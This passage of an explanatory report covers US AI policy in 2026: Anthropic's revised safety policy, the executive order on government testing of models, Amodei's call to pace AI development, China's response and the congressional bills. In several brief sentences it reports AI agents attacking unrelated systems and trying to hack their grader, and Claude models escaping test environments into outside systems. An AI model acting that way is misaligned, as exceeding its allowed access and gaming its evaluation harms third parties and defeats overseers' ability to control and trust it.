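Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but warmed to it. They think it makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will weaken their own promises without adding risk reports like Anthropic's. They also argue that a company that believes only collective action will work should campaign harder for regulation. But they doubt that Anthropic would ever have paused, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise it would not keep. They particularly like the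 risk reports, though Anthropic still largely evaluates itself.

Karnofsky predicted that Anthropic would find it easier to be honest about its models once an alarming conclusion no longer forced it to stop. A partial test came in November 2026. While preparing to sell shares to the public, the company told investors that it might soon reach its threshold for AI speeding up AI research and might rewrite the policy again (Ghosts in the Machine's *Anthropic* (2026)). On 10 November it declared that it had reached the threshold, based on what it expected from future models (Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). This threshold derives from one that Karnofsky had feared declaring under the old policy.

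The declaration gives his prediction some support, but a company selling shares must legally disclose risks and may also want to advertise how powerful its technology is. Anthropic also may not have been prompt. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

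On 30 November, after Amodei had called for the whole industry to slow down, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could catch up (Eadicicco 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The commitment it had removed in February covered training as well as release.

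## May and June 2026: an order on testing AI models is postponed, cut and signed

On 21 May 2026 President Trump called off the signing of an executive order that would have invited AI companies to let the government examine their strongest models before release. He told reporters that morning that the order might get in the way of America's lead over China. Twelve days later he signed almost the same text. Unlike Trump, Newsom did not mention China when he vetoed SB 1047, and neither did Anthropic when it dropped its commitment to pause.

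### Mythos alarms the White House

In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company gave it only to selected organisations. Officials had known about it since February, and by April they were worried about critical infrastructure, according to The Daily Beast's *Secret White House Rift Leaks After Trump's Sudden U-Turn*, which relays reporting by Politico. OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber added to their concern. Until then, defending against hacking had not been a priority for the administration. Trump had cut money and staff at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian government networks, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 20 May.

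The government already had voluntary testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI through CAISI, the former AI Safety Institute. On 5 May CAISI announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (AI Law Wiki (2026)), but it deleted the details from its website within days. In *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*, Görgen (2026) connects the deletion with a struggle between the Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies over who should evaluate models.

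Officials and Trump supporters also disagreed about how strict a new system should be. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, compared it on television to the Food and Drug Administration, which decides whether companies may sell a drug. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, reportedly played this down. Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump supporters wanted mandatory tests. David Sacks had left his job as Trump's AI adviser in March but still co-chaired a presidential council on science. He argued that Chinese and other models would have advanced hacking abilities within six months anyway, so the government should strengthen American computer systems and leave American companies alone.

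### What the draft asked of companies

Most of the draft was about the government's own defences. It also directed the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where agencies and companies could coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes.

The part about AI developers was short. Agencies would design classified tests of hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer could ask whether its model qualified and, if it did, could give the government early access. The developer and the government would then choose "trusted partners" to use the model before other customers, so that defenders could find and fix flaws first.

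The table compares the draft order with the signed one. A source gave the draft to Gizmodo, which reported on it in *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*. The signed order is the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

| Subject | May draft | Order signed on 2 June |
|---|---|---|
| Government's early access | Up to 90 days before release to trusted partners | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners |
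| Participation | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Models covered | Those the NSA director designates because of their hacking abilities | The same |
| Licensing | A clause that this part of the order authorises no mandatory licence, clearance or permit | The same clause, word for word |
| Commerce Department's role | Agencies consult the head of its standards institute | Agencies consult the commerce secretary, through the head of that institute |

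News reports conflict on whether the draft was mandatory. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* described its 90-day testing as mandatory, while Engadget's *Trump postpones AI oversight executive order* reported that officials had started with a compulsory version and weakened it. The leaked text shows that the version Trump refused to sign was voluntary. Engadget could still be right about an earlier stage, because the administration had floated a required review in early May, then backed away from it.

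The leaked text also already contained the clause against licensing, so if Sacks won that clause, as is commonly reported, he did so before 21 May. A source quoted in Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* said that he and Ryan Baasch, Hassett's deputy, had pushed for it.

Still, a company might have found it hard to decline. A senior White House official told Politico that the system "wasn't mandatory", but that all the companies had agreed to abide by it. The public could also have waited longer for a model than the number of days given in either text, because both periods end at the release to trusted partners, and general release could come later.

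### From 19 May to 2 June

E&E News' *Trump's big AI order could land as soon as Thursday* reported that the White House began describing the order to industry officials on the night of Tuesday 19 May. Officials who had worked on the text had briefed Sacks earlier that week. He told them he could live with it but wanted a shorter period of early access, according to a Washington Post account reprinted as *Silicon override* (2026).

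On Wednesday the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a ceremony the next afternoon. That night Sacks started to object, and officials kept arguing until late about how burdensome the order would be.

On Thursday morning Sacks phoned Trump without telling the officials in charge of the order. According to *Trump yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns* (Cai, Haslett and Wendler, 2026), he said that companies were already cooperating and that federal reviews would slow innovation and hurt the United States in its race with China. Later that morning, at an Oval Office event about refrigerants, Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order. He said "we're leading China, we're leading everybody" and that he did not want to get in the way of that lead. The White House cancelled the signing ceremony about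 three hours before the start, when some executives were already flying to Washington (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026, *AI Governance by Phone Call*).

Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg also spoke to Trump, but reports differ on when. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* put their calls between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. The Washington Post gave them some of the credit for the reversal but put the calls on Thursday afternoon, after Trump had announced his decision. Musk said that Trump called him only after declining to sign and that he did not know what was in the order. Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?* reported that Meta also said Zuckerberg's conversation came afterwards. Their calls may have made Trump surer of his decision, but only Sacks is clearly on record as having reached him before he made it.

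Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, then revived the proposal. WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* reports that executives at several of the largest AI companies helped by telling the administration that it could not put off an order forever while models kept getting more powerful. Officials worked through the last weekend of May. On Monday 1 June, Wiles and Bessent attended a White House meeting that Sacks joined by phone, and Trump approved a 30-day version that night. Aides finished the text on Tuesday morning, and Trump signed it in private. NTD's *Trump Signs AI ‘Cyber Defense’ Executive Order* (2026) reported the signing by early afternoon.

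### Did the race with China move him?

The claim that the China argument influenced Trump passes the hoop test. Sacks made the argument to him before he decided, and Trump repeated it within hours. The reports of what Sacks said come from anonymous officials, but some of them were on the losing side and had no reason to credit him with a patriotic motive. Trump also had little time to prepare an explanation.

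Trump did not need much time to come up with a remark about beating China, though, since most American politicians can make one without preparation. It also sounds better than admitting that an investor had talked him out of an order his own staff had spent weeks negotiating. The same day, he said the order "could have been a blocker" while discussing what AI was doing for the American economy, and he could have had that worry without any competition from China.

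Sacks had also warned him that voluntary reviews could become compulsory, that they might delay small updates, and that a future administration could abuse them. Officials answered that the order would not delay minor updates and could not bind a later president. Because Sacks made several arguments at once, the phone call alone doesn't show which of them persuaded him.

The changes Trump made before signing are more informative. If he had mainly feared a hidden licensing system, he would presumably have asked for stronger language against one, but that clause stayed the same. A technology industry source told Axios there were questions about why the Treasury should lead on software flaws. The Treasury still leads the clearinghouse under the signed order, so that dispute can't have been decisive either. Four people told Politico that the White House delayed the signing partly because several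 chief executives could not come. That would explain postponing a ceremony, but not a complaint about the text, and Trump eventually signed without an audience.

The main change was to cut the maximum period of early access from 90 days to 30. Someone worried about China might well ask for this. If Chinese models were six months from matching the hacking abilities of American ones, as Sacks had suggested, a 90-day delay would use up half of that lead, and a 30-day delay would use up a sixth. But a company can train its next model while the government examines the last one, so a delay reduces America's lead in released products more than its lead in what its companies can build.

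The companies had their own reasons for wanting a shorter wait, and industry officials had asked for 14 days. Long reviews also posed a practical problem, which Frazier and Rozenshtein credit Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute with pointing out. Companies had recently released six models in three months. At that rate, the government would be reviewing about six models at once if each review took 90 days, and about two if each took 30.

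The race with China doesn't explain Sacks's change of mind very well, because he believed in it both when he told officials he could live with the order and when he phoned Trump. Politico's account suggests that complaints from industry changed his mind. One of Axios' sources gave a simpler explanation of Trump's decision to postpone the order, that he "just hates regulation". That may be true, but he presumably still hated regulation when he signed the order on 2 June, so it doesn't explain the postponement by itself.

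Industry support explains the decisions to postpone the order and then sign it better than either China or a dislike of regulation, because it is the only one of the three that clearly changed between the two decisions. According to WIRED's sources, Trump approved the order once he felt there was enough support from industry for a 30-day period. Their account includes no new estimate of how far behind Chinese companies were. The China argument may well have made Sacks more persuasive and the postponement easier to defend, but it probably contributed at most to a twelve-day delay and a shorter period of early access.

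### Supporters of the order also cited China

Some officials argued that without a review process, China could manipulate new American models to attack the United States. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, and his deputy for research, Emil Michael, reportedly wanted more control than the order offered, partly to keep the technology from China. Hegseth had also ordered the use of AI in military systems, but wanting the armed forces to adopt it quickly is compatible with wanting the government to inspect it first.

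Both camps cited China, so concern about China alone could not settle the dispute. They disagreed about whether slower releases or models that an enemy could exploit put America in more danger. The second concern resembles what Zuckerberg told the Senate in 2018 about Russian operatives.

Neither the signed order nor the accompanying fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), names China. Both refer to theft or attacks by "adversaries" and to American dominance. Anthropic welcomed the order as a step in "strengthening America's leadership in AI". The signing allowed Bessent to explore talks with China about a similar arrangement between the two countries, a step that had been on hold while the administration settled its own policy.

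Observers disagreed about who had won. Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, said in the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) that Sacks had won a delay but "lost the war" because the final document was practically unchanged. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* described the delay and the softer text as further evidence of technology executives' influence over the White House.

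Both views are defensible. The order Trump signed was weaker than the May draft because it cut the government's time with a model by two thirds. But it was stronger than the policy before May, when CAISI had only agreements with individual companies, because it gave agencies a standing process for deciding which models needed review. The signed order was still much weaker than the reporting duty in Biden's order, which Trump had revoked in 2025.

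The order was narrow because it was justified on national security grounds. The NSA designates models only for their hacking abilities, so the process would not cover a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking. Görgen adds that the FDA publishes its evaluations and people can challenge its decisions in court, while intelligence agencies work mostly in secret. Politico reported that industry officials had asked for the intelligence agencies to lead the reviews.

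### What happened under the order

Within weeks, the administration went much further than the order's voluntary process. In the second week of June it barred foreigners from using Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's new public model, the Brennan Center (2026) reported. The ban was imposed through export controls, which also covered the related Mythos 5 and, according to PYMNTS, blocked the release. On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to a small, government-vetted group. OpenAI said this should not become "the long-term default" (RANE, 2026).

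On 21 May Trump called off a voluntary review, citing the US lead over China, but a month later his administration was holding back the newest models from two leading American companies. RANE, a risk analysis firm, warned that such limits could hand Chinese rivals a victory. This was essentially Sacks's argument, but this time it did not prevail. The export controls are consistent with a race against China, since they kept an American model from foreigners, but OpenAI's limited release also kept GPT-5.6 from most Americans. By November both companies had newer models on general release.

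Sacks's fear of hidden licensing now looked more reasonable. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the order had in effect created an involuntary approval system. However, the government used export controls against Anthropic before it had started the order's voluntary process, so that power did not come from the order. Frazier and Rozenshtein had warned in May that without a settled process, the government would intervene case by case and behind closed doors. In June, Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser, called the result an "almost vibes-based system".

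The administration finished the voluntary framework by its deadline at the start of August and presented it to companies including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI on 4 August, but decided not to publish it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling" (Fortune, 2026). Some in the industry worried that companies that had not been briefed might not join because they knew too little about the framework (Semafor).

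People briefed on the framework told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that it covers only closed models (those whose weights the developer keeps private) that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks. It therefore leaves out Chinese open models such as Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen. A source told Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the framework depends on companies wanting to stay in the government's "good graces", and "China doesn't care about that." This gives some support to the complaint that reviews burden American developers more than Chinese ones, although open American models are exempt too. Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026) reports that officials told companies they were considering extending the framework to open models.

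The framework was still secret on 13 October. Outsiders did not know exactly which models it covered, who had access to its terms, or whether a participating company could still share its models with other governments (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*).

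## September to December 2026: company leaders ask for a slower pace

In an open letter on 28 July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies urged the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. They were asking for something much stronger than the secret testing framework that the administration showed companies a week later.

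The letter called for an international effort, so it largely avoided the objection that China would carry on while America slowed down. AI Futures' *How to pace the US frontier*, a response to the letter, went further, suggesting that the United States might begin alone. One reason was that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, because they would have less capable American models to draw on. This depends on how much Chinese developers rely on American models. Anthropic thinks the reliance is considerable, since its *2028* paper listed training on American models' outputs among the ways China could stay close.

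### Amodei changes his mind

In January, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the idea of stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable" (*The Adolescence of Technology*, 2026). He gave the race argument as his reason, saying that if companies in democratic countries slowed down, authoritarian countries would keep going. By June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he was comparing the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello.

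On Saturday 12 September, Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, because it was increasingly able to help build the next generation of AI. The second is an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, including those of the AI company Hugging Face, and tried to hack the program that was grading them. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet.

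Neither reason involves China, and his view of China had hardly changed. In the same essay, he asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and chipmaking equipment.

Amodei also explained why he had not supported a pause in 2023. Models were then too weak to deceive anyone or carry out a cyberattack, so studying their dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways researchers can examine. He thought spending an extra year or two on making models safe could greatly reduce the risk.

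His plan has three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. Anthropic committed only to the first step.

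*‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that by that night, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had publicly agreed with him. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had spoken against a slowdown two days earlier. Slower data-centre construction and tighter chip controls could both reduce Nvidia's sales, so Huang had commercial reasons to dislike the plan. But the other three gave up very little by supporting it, because the steps that would slow a company down required everyone to act together.

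In November, Amodei (2026) turned the second step into an outline for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and auditing, evaluators inside the leading labs, government power to block risky training, and a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself. Under the speed limit, a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

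### How a lead could buy time

Amodei uses the rivalry with China as a reason both to keep going and to think America can slow down. He believes that authoritarian states must not build the most powerful AI first, which rules out stopping. But if chip controls keep China well behind, American companies can give up some of their lead to work on safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner made the same connection in 2024 in *IIId. The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, writing that "every month of lead will matter for safety too."

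The argument starts from the claim that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that America cannot simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts this danger more than he demonstrates it. A country can lead on some capabilities and not others, and a slightly better model does not obviously give it military dominance over a rival with more factories, engineers and energy. Bauschard also sees a contradiction, because if AI becomes powerful enough to make those advantages irrelevant, it is unclear why the United States would still control it.

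This criticism is fair, but it weakens the plan less than it seems to, because America has more room to slow down if a Chinese lead is less dangerous than Amodei thinks.

Whether chip controls can preserve the lead is a more practical question. As a hypothetical example of why it matters, suppose the best American models are four months ahead, and American companies wait 60 days before using each new model to build the next. Two waits would use up the lead if nothing else changed. The actual loss would be smaller because engineers could keep working with older models during each wait, and smaller still if Chinese developers also slowed down.

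Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that months are the wrong measure of America's lead over China. America has about nine times as much AI computing power as China, and Astral Codex Ten puts the ratio at ten to one and growing. As AI takes over more of the research, a country with more computing power can run more AI researchers and more experiments at once, so it could slow down now and still move faster later.

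However, China might pool its computing power while American companies keep theirs separate, an objection Parrack considers. If five American companies split nine units equally, each would have only 1.8 times as much as a China that pooled its one unit. A large advantage in chips has also not produced a comparably large one in models so far. Kimi K3 beat American systems on several benchmarks in July 2026. Parrack's forecast that computing power will matter more once AI does most of the research may be right, but it assumes that the controls hold, and Trump had already loosened them in December 2025 by letting Nvidia sell H200 chips to China.

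The weakest premise is that Americans would use a lead to improve safety. The United States already had a large advantage in computing power in 2025, yet the federal government spent much of that year removing safety rules. A national lead would not make companies slow down either, because American companies would still be competing with each other. In February, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause partly because of this competition.

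Amodei evidently sees this, since his second step is an agreement among companies in democratic countries. He warns that some useful forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support. A lead over China would make a slowdown less risky for the country, but the slowdown would still require an agreement or a law.

### Trump, Sacks and the case against slowing down

Trump responded on Monday 14 September with a series of social media posts. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called the warnings part of a "sick conspiracy", accused Democrats of stoking the panic, and compared fear of AI to the Russia investigation and climate change, which he also calls hoaxes. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and argued that any slowdown would squander America's lead over China.

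If the danger is a hoax, there is no reason to slow down, whether or not China is competing. The China argument matters only to someone who thinks the danger might be real and has to weigh it against the risk of falling behind. Trump's other beliefs were enough to lead him to his conclusion without the China argument, as Marc Andreessen's were in his 2023 essay.

Some commentators did cite China as a reason to oppose the slowdown. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sided with Trump. Amodei's plan included tighter chip controls, so a critic who calls it a gift to China also has to explain why the controls would fail or why the lead they protect would be too small. The charge would be strong against a plan for America to slow down alone and leave China's access to chips unchanged.

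David Sacks made different arguments. Shortly before Trump's posts, he and his podcast co-hosts suggested that the wave of warnings was a coordinated "psyop" tied to the election season and the growing threat from open-source AI. He later called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December, meaning that companies bend regulation to serve their own interests, often by making it harder for others to compete. Whether that accusation is right doesn't depend on whether any of Anthropic's competitors are Chinese.

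The accusation has some merit. A rich company that already tests its models can meet a testing requirement more easily than a new one, and a speed limit makes it harder for anyone to overtake the leaders. But the speed limit would also restrict Anthropic, which said in November that it had reached its own threshold for AI speeding up AI research. A rule can suit Anthropic's business and still make AI safer, so the accusation is more a reason to examine the plan's details than to reject it.

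In May, Sacks had warned Trump that even voluntary government reviews would hurt America in its race with China. His arguments changed more than his position, which suggests his opposition to regulation does not depend on the China argument.

### Beijing's answer

China's commerce ministry also responded on 14 September, taking the essay as more evidence that America wants "technological hegemony", according to the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, noted that the ministry was treating a chief executive's personal blog post as White House policy. "Cold War script" is the headline's summary of the Chinese reaction.

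The Global Times also quoted three Chinese researchers. Xiang Ligang, who comments on telecoms policy, said that Amodei wants China's cooperation on slowing AI while trying to deny it chips and widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University said that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen, said that once people describe AI as deciding national security and the future of civilisation, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure" instead of an ordinary business.

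Anthropic argued in May that a large American lead would make China more willing to negotiate about safety. But as Xiang pointed out, a government that sees a safety proposal as a way to keep it behind has a reason to reject the proposal, even if it shares the worry about safety. The ministry's remark is only weak evidence that China would do so, because a government can easily make an angry public statement and still hold private talks.

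Eleven days later, Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington, and the White House announced that the two countries would set up a channel to communicate about AI incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Xi said that AI must develop under human control (*China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026)). Amodei welcomed the channel, but his essay probably did little to create it, because Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had been free to explore talks with China since June.

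In November an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that the strongest models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, a rapid cycle of AI improving itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Thomas Mahnken had told the House's China committee in 2025 that nobody in China was discussing such risks, a claim the essay makes harder to maintain. The essay does not show that Beijing would agree to slow down, especially on terms that leave China behind.

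### Why the leaders spoke up when they did

Amodei wanted America to stay ahead of China both in January, when he dismissed a slowdown, and in September, when he asked for one. The race argument therefore can't explain why he changed his mind. Faster progress and the agents' attacks fit the timing much better. By 10 September, Anthropic had also reported four cases in which its own Claude models got out of test environments and into other organisations' systems.

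Anthropic's staff probably influenced Amodei too. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) starts a chronology of the public argument with this post, which had 172 million views. Amodei published four days later. He did not list the resignation among his reasons, but a chief executive would be unlikely to admit that a departing employee had pressured him into acting. He took his central phrase, "pacing the frontier", from the employees' letter and linked to it.

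The midterm elections explain the November plan better than they explain the September essay. Parekh's *AI: Pacing 2.0* (2026) notes that on 3 November the Democrats won control of both houses of Congress, starting in January. A company that expected new legislation would have good reason to publish its preferred version early.

The companies' financial interests are harder to assess. Anthropic was preparing for a public share sale, and its leaked prospectus included both a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and a warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Altman said OpenAI would delay its share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions", although the company was reportedly trying to raise at least $30 billion privately. Leading companies lose less from a slowdown that binds everyone than from pausing alone, so they have a selfish reason to ask for a common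 rule. But a company that sincerely feared its own technology would also ask for one.

China did affect how much Amodei asked for. In November he again rejected a general pause and wrote that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He had other reasons too, including AI's benefits and his belief that companies can build it safely, so he might have opposed a pause even without a Chinese competitor. But he presents the race as a limit on how far America can slow down.

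### What had changed by December

| Change | Date | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| US–China channel for AI incidents | 25 September | Covers communication, not the pace of development |
| White House accord with six companies | 29 September | Creates no legal duty |
| Six METR staff get employee-like access at Anthropic | Announced 15 October | Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| OpenAI's agreements with four outside assessors | Mid-November | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |
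| Anthropic's own speed limit | By November | Voluntary, and lasts 14 days |
| Anthropic pauses the general release of new advanced models | 30 November | Does not cover training |

Two weeks after calling the danger a hoax, Trump hosted the signing of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his new official term for AI. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed. They agreed that companies building frontier models should monitor what their models can do, have an internal team check that monitoring, hire an independent auditor, and have a board committee oversee it all (Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). They also said that companies should make sure their models do not hack systems in unintended ways, which looks more like a response to the summer's incidents than to China.

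Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it did not require anyone to slow down. That may be why Huang could sign it alongside Amodei, who called it only "a start". On the same day, OpenAI launched a set of products meant to make AI more capable and independent (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Trump could believe in the race and still support a safety commitment, as long as it was voluntary and did not affect speed.

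The arrangements for outside assessors went further because they gave outsiders new access. Anthropic cannot veto reports by METR's staff, whom it compared to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. OpenAI's four assessors, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each work within an agreed scope. Neither company had to slow down much to do this, and neither waited for a larger lead over China.

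Anthropic's speed limit is a better measure of what a company will give up on its own. Its 14-day wait is less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei suggested for the law. This fits his view that a company can slow down much further if its competitors have to do the same, but it also shows how little he would risk if they didn't.

Anthropic's pause in releases on 30 November was the most costly step, because the company earns its money by selling access to its models. Chinese developers were still only months behind, so at least one company was willing to delay without the comfortable lead its chief executive had asked for. The pause may have had more to do with the condition of Anthropic's unreleased models than with the pacing plan. Six days earlier, Axios had reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be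 safely released.

By early December, no federal law limited how fast a company could develop AI, and Amodei's speed limit was still only a proposal. The government had acted on another request he made in September, to stop Chinese companies from remotely using advanced chips in data centres outside China. A rule that took effect on 19 November requires a licence for chips in data centres that supply Chinese companies with significant computing power. The rule places no safety duty on American developers, and Amodei's essay may not have influenced it, since many others had wanted such a rule.

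## Congress in 2026: preemption, safety duties and chip controls

By early December 2026 Congress was close to passing three bills to keep advanced chips and chipmaking tools from China, but it had not required any American company to test or audit an AI model. Members of both parties said throughout the year that America was in an AI race with China, but they used the argument for so many purposes that its effect on any one of them is hard to judge.

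### One argument, many policies

In January Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said that the United States "is in an AI arms race with China" while discussing a bill to let the president waive some environmental rules for mineral refineries. Roll Call's *Winning the AI ‘arms race’ holds appeal for both parties* called the remark routine and found politicians making similar ones to support quite different requests. Guthrie had earlier compared the two countries' high-speed railways to argue for faster broadband permits. Jake Ellzey, a Texas Republican, wanted investment in energy for data centres, and Andy Barr, a Kentucky Republican, wanted more coal. Gregory Meeks, a New York Democrat, wanted tighter limits on chip sales and accused the administration of "ceding our advantages in the AI race".

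Blake Moore, a Utah Republican, told a House subcommittee he worried that "we just keep saying it and what strategies do we have?" Joe Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, told Roll Call that the competition with China was real, but that people used the race story to "unlock" policies Congress should judge on their merits.

Barr's record shows that a legislator's talk of an AI race can be a poor predictor of his vote. He told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that America was "on the precipice of losing the AI race" because China was building coal-fired power plants. But he was one of only two committee members who voted against the year's main chip bill.

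Kyle Chan, the Brookings specialist, testified to Congress that spring. According to Capelouto, he said China was "running several different AI races" at once, and recommended export controls, help for data centres and support for open-source models. He expected the winner to be whoever best turned AI into broad economic gains, which might not be whoever built the strongest model. If he is right, a few weeks of extra testing before a release would set America back only slightly in the race that matters most, though most members who warn about China don't draw that conclusion.

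In March, the White House published a framework for Congress, arguing that states should not regulate AI development because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security (Biometric Update, *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*). That argument supports replacing state rules with federal ones, whether the federal rules are strict or lenient.

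In April, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont held a panel on the "existential threat" from AI with two Chinese scholars, and allies of the technology industry criticised him for it. Around the same time, the head of the American Edge Project, which has taken money from Meta, wrote that Beijing was "trying to talk us into handcuffing ourselves." He was writing about opposition to data centres, and experts told Capelouto it was far-fetched to think China was driving that opposition.

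Attacks like these make the person proposing a safety rule look like a dupe, without anyone having to show that the rule would slow America down. They could also discourage senators from meeting Chinese scientists, whose cooperation any agreement on AI risk would need. However, Capelouto names no senator who changed position because of the attacks, and five months later Trump himself agreed with Xi Jinping to set up a channel for AI incidents.

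### Federal audits in exchange for state laws

On 4 June Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. For three years it would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not laws on how people use them. In return, it would have imposed new federal duties on large developers.

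Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) sets out the draft's main safety duties. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish a framework for catastrophic risk, covering how it protects model weights, responds to safety incidents and handles the danger of a model escaping oversight inside the company. The draft defines catastrophic risk much as California's SB 53 does. Breaking the rules could cost a developer up to $1 million a day.

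The draft was a much better offer to supporters of safety rules than the ten-year ban that the Senate removed by 99 votes to 1 in 2025, which came with no federal duties. Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, with state attorneys general helping to enforce the federal version. But it would also have blocked a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data. Developers in Texas or Florida would have gained duties, but no state could have gone further than Congress on model development for three years.

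Some of the loudest opposition came from people who wanted stricter rules. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake", and his group ran advertisements against it in Trahan's home state. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked that the draft addressed catastrophic risk but thought it did too little to justify overriding the states. Their objections had nothing to do with China, so the draft's difficulties are poor evidence that the race argument was holding back safety law.

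### The FRONTIER Act

The sponsors, joined by two more Republicans and two more Democrats, rewrote the safety part and introduced it on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act. One of the new Democrats, Scott Peters of California, had asked Newsom to veto SB 1047 in 2024. Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that works on AI auditing, had worried about the June draft. In a reaction collected by Capitol Releases, Purser called the new bill the strongest AI safety proposal so far and particularly liked its narrower preemption and auditing rules.

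The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and sorts them by their finances over the previous three years.

| Group | Revenue over three years | AI spending over three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large developers | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an independent auditor every year |
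| Very large developers | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | The same, plus an assessment by a verifier that the Commerce Department licenses |

A company would also have to publish a justification within 30 days of any significant change to its framework. Anthropic and OpenAI have both voluntarily explained why they rewrote their frameworks, but OpenAI gave no reason for loosening some of its rules in April 2025. This bill would probably have required it to give one.

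According to PolicyRisk's *FRONTIER Act*, the commerce secretary could suspend or limit a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. This power is stronger than any in SB 53.

Licensed verifiers would check whether a company had reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's "anticipated benefits" to outweigh the remaining risk. The bill's definition doesn't specify which benefits count, so a company could argue that keeping America ahead of China is one of them and that it justifies accepting more danger. Regulators might reject this argument.

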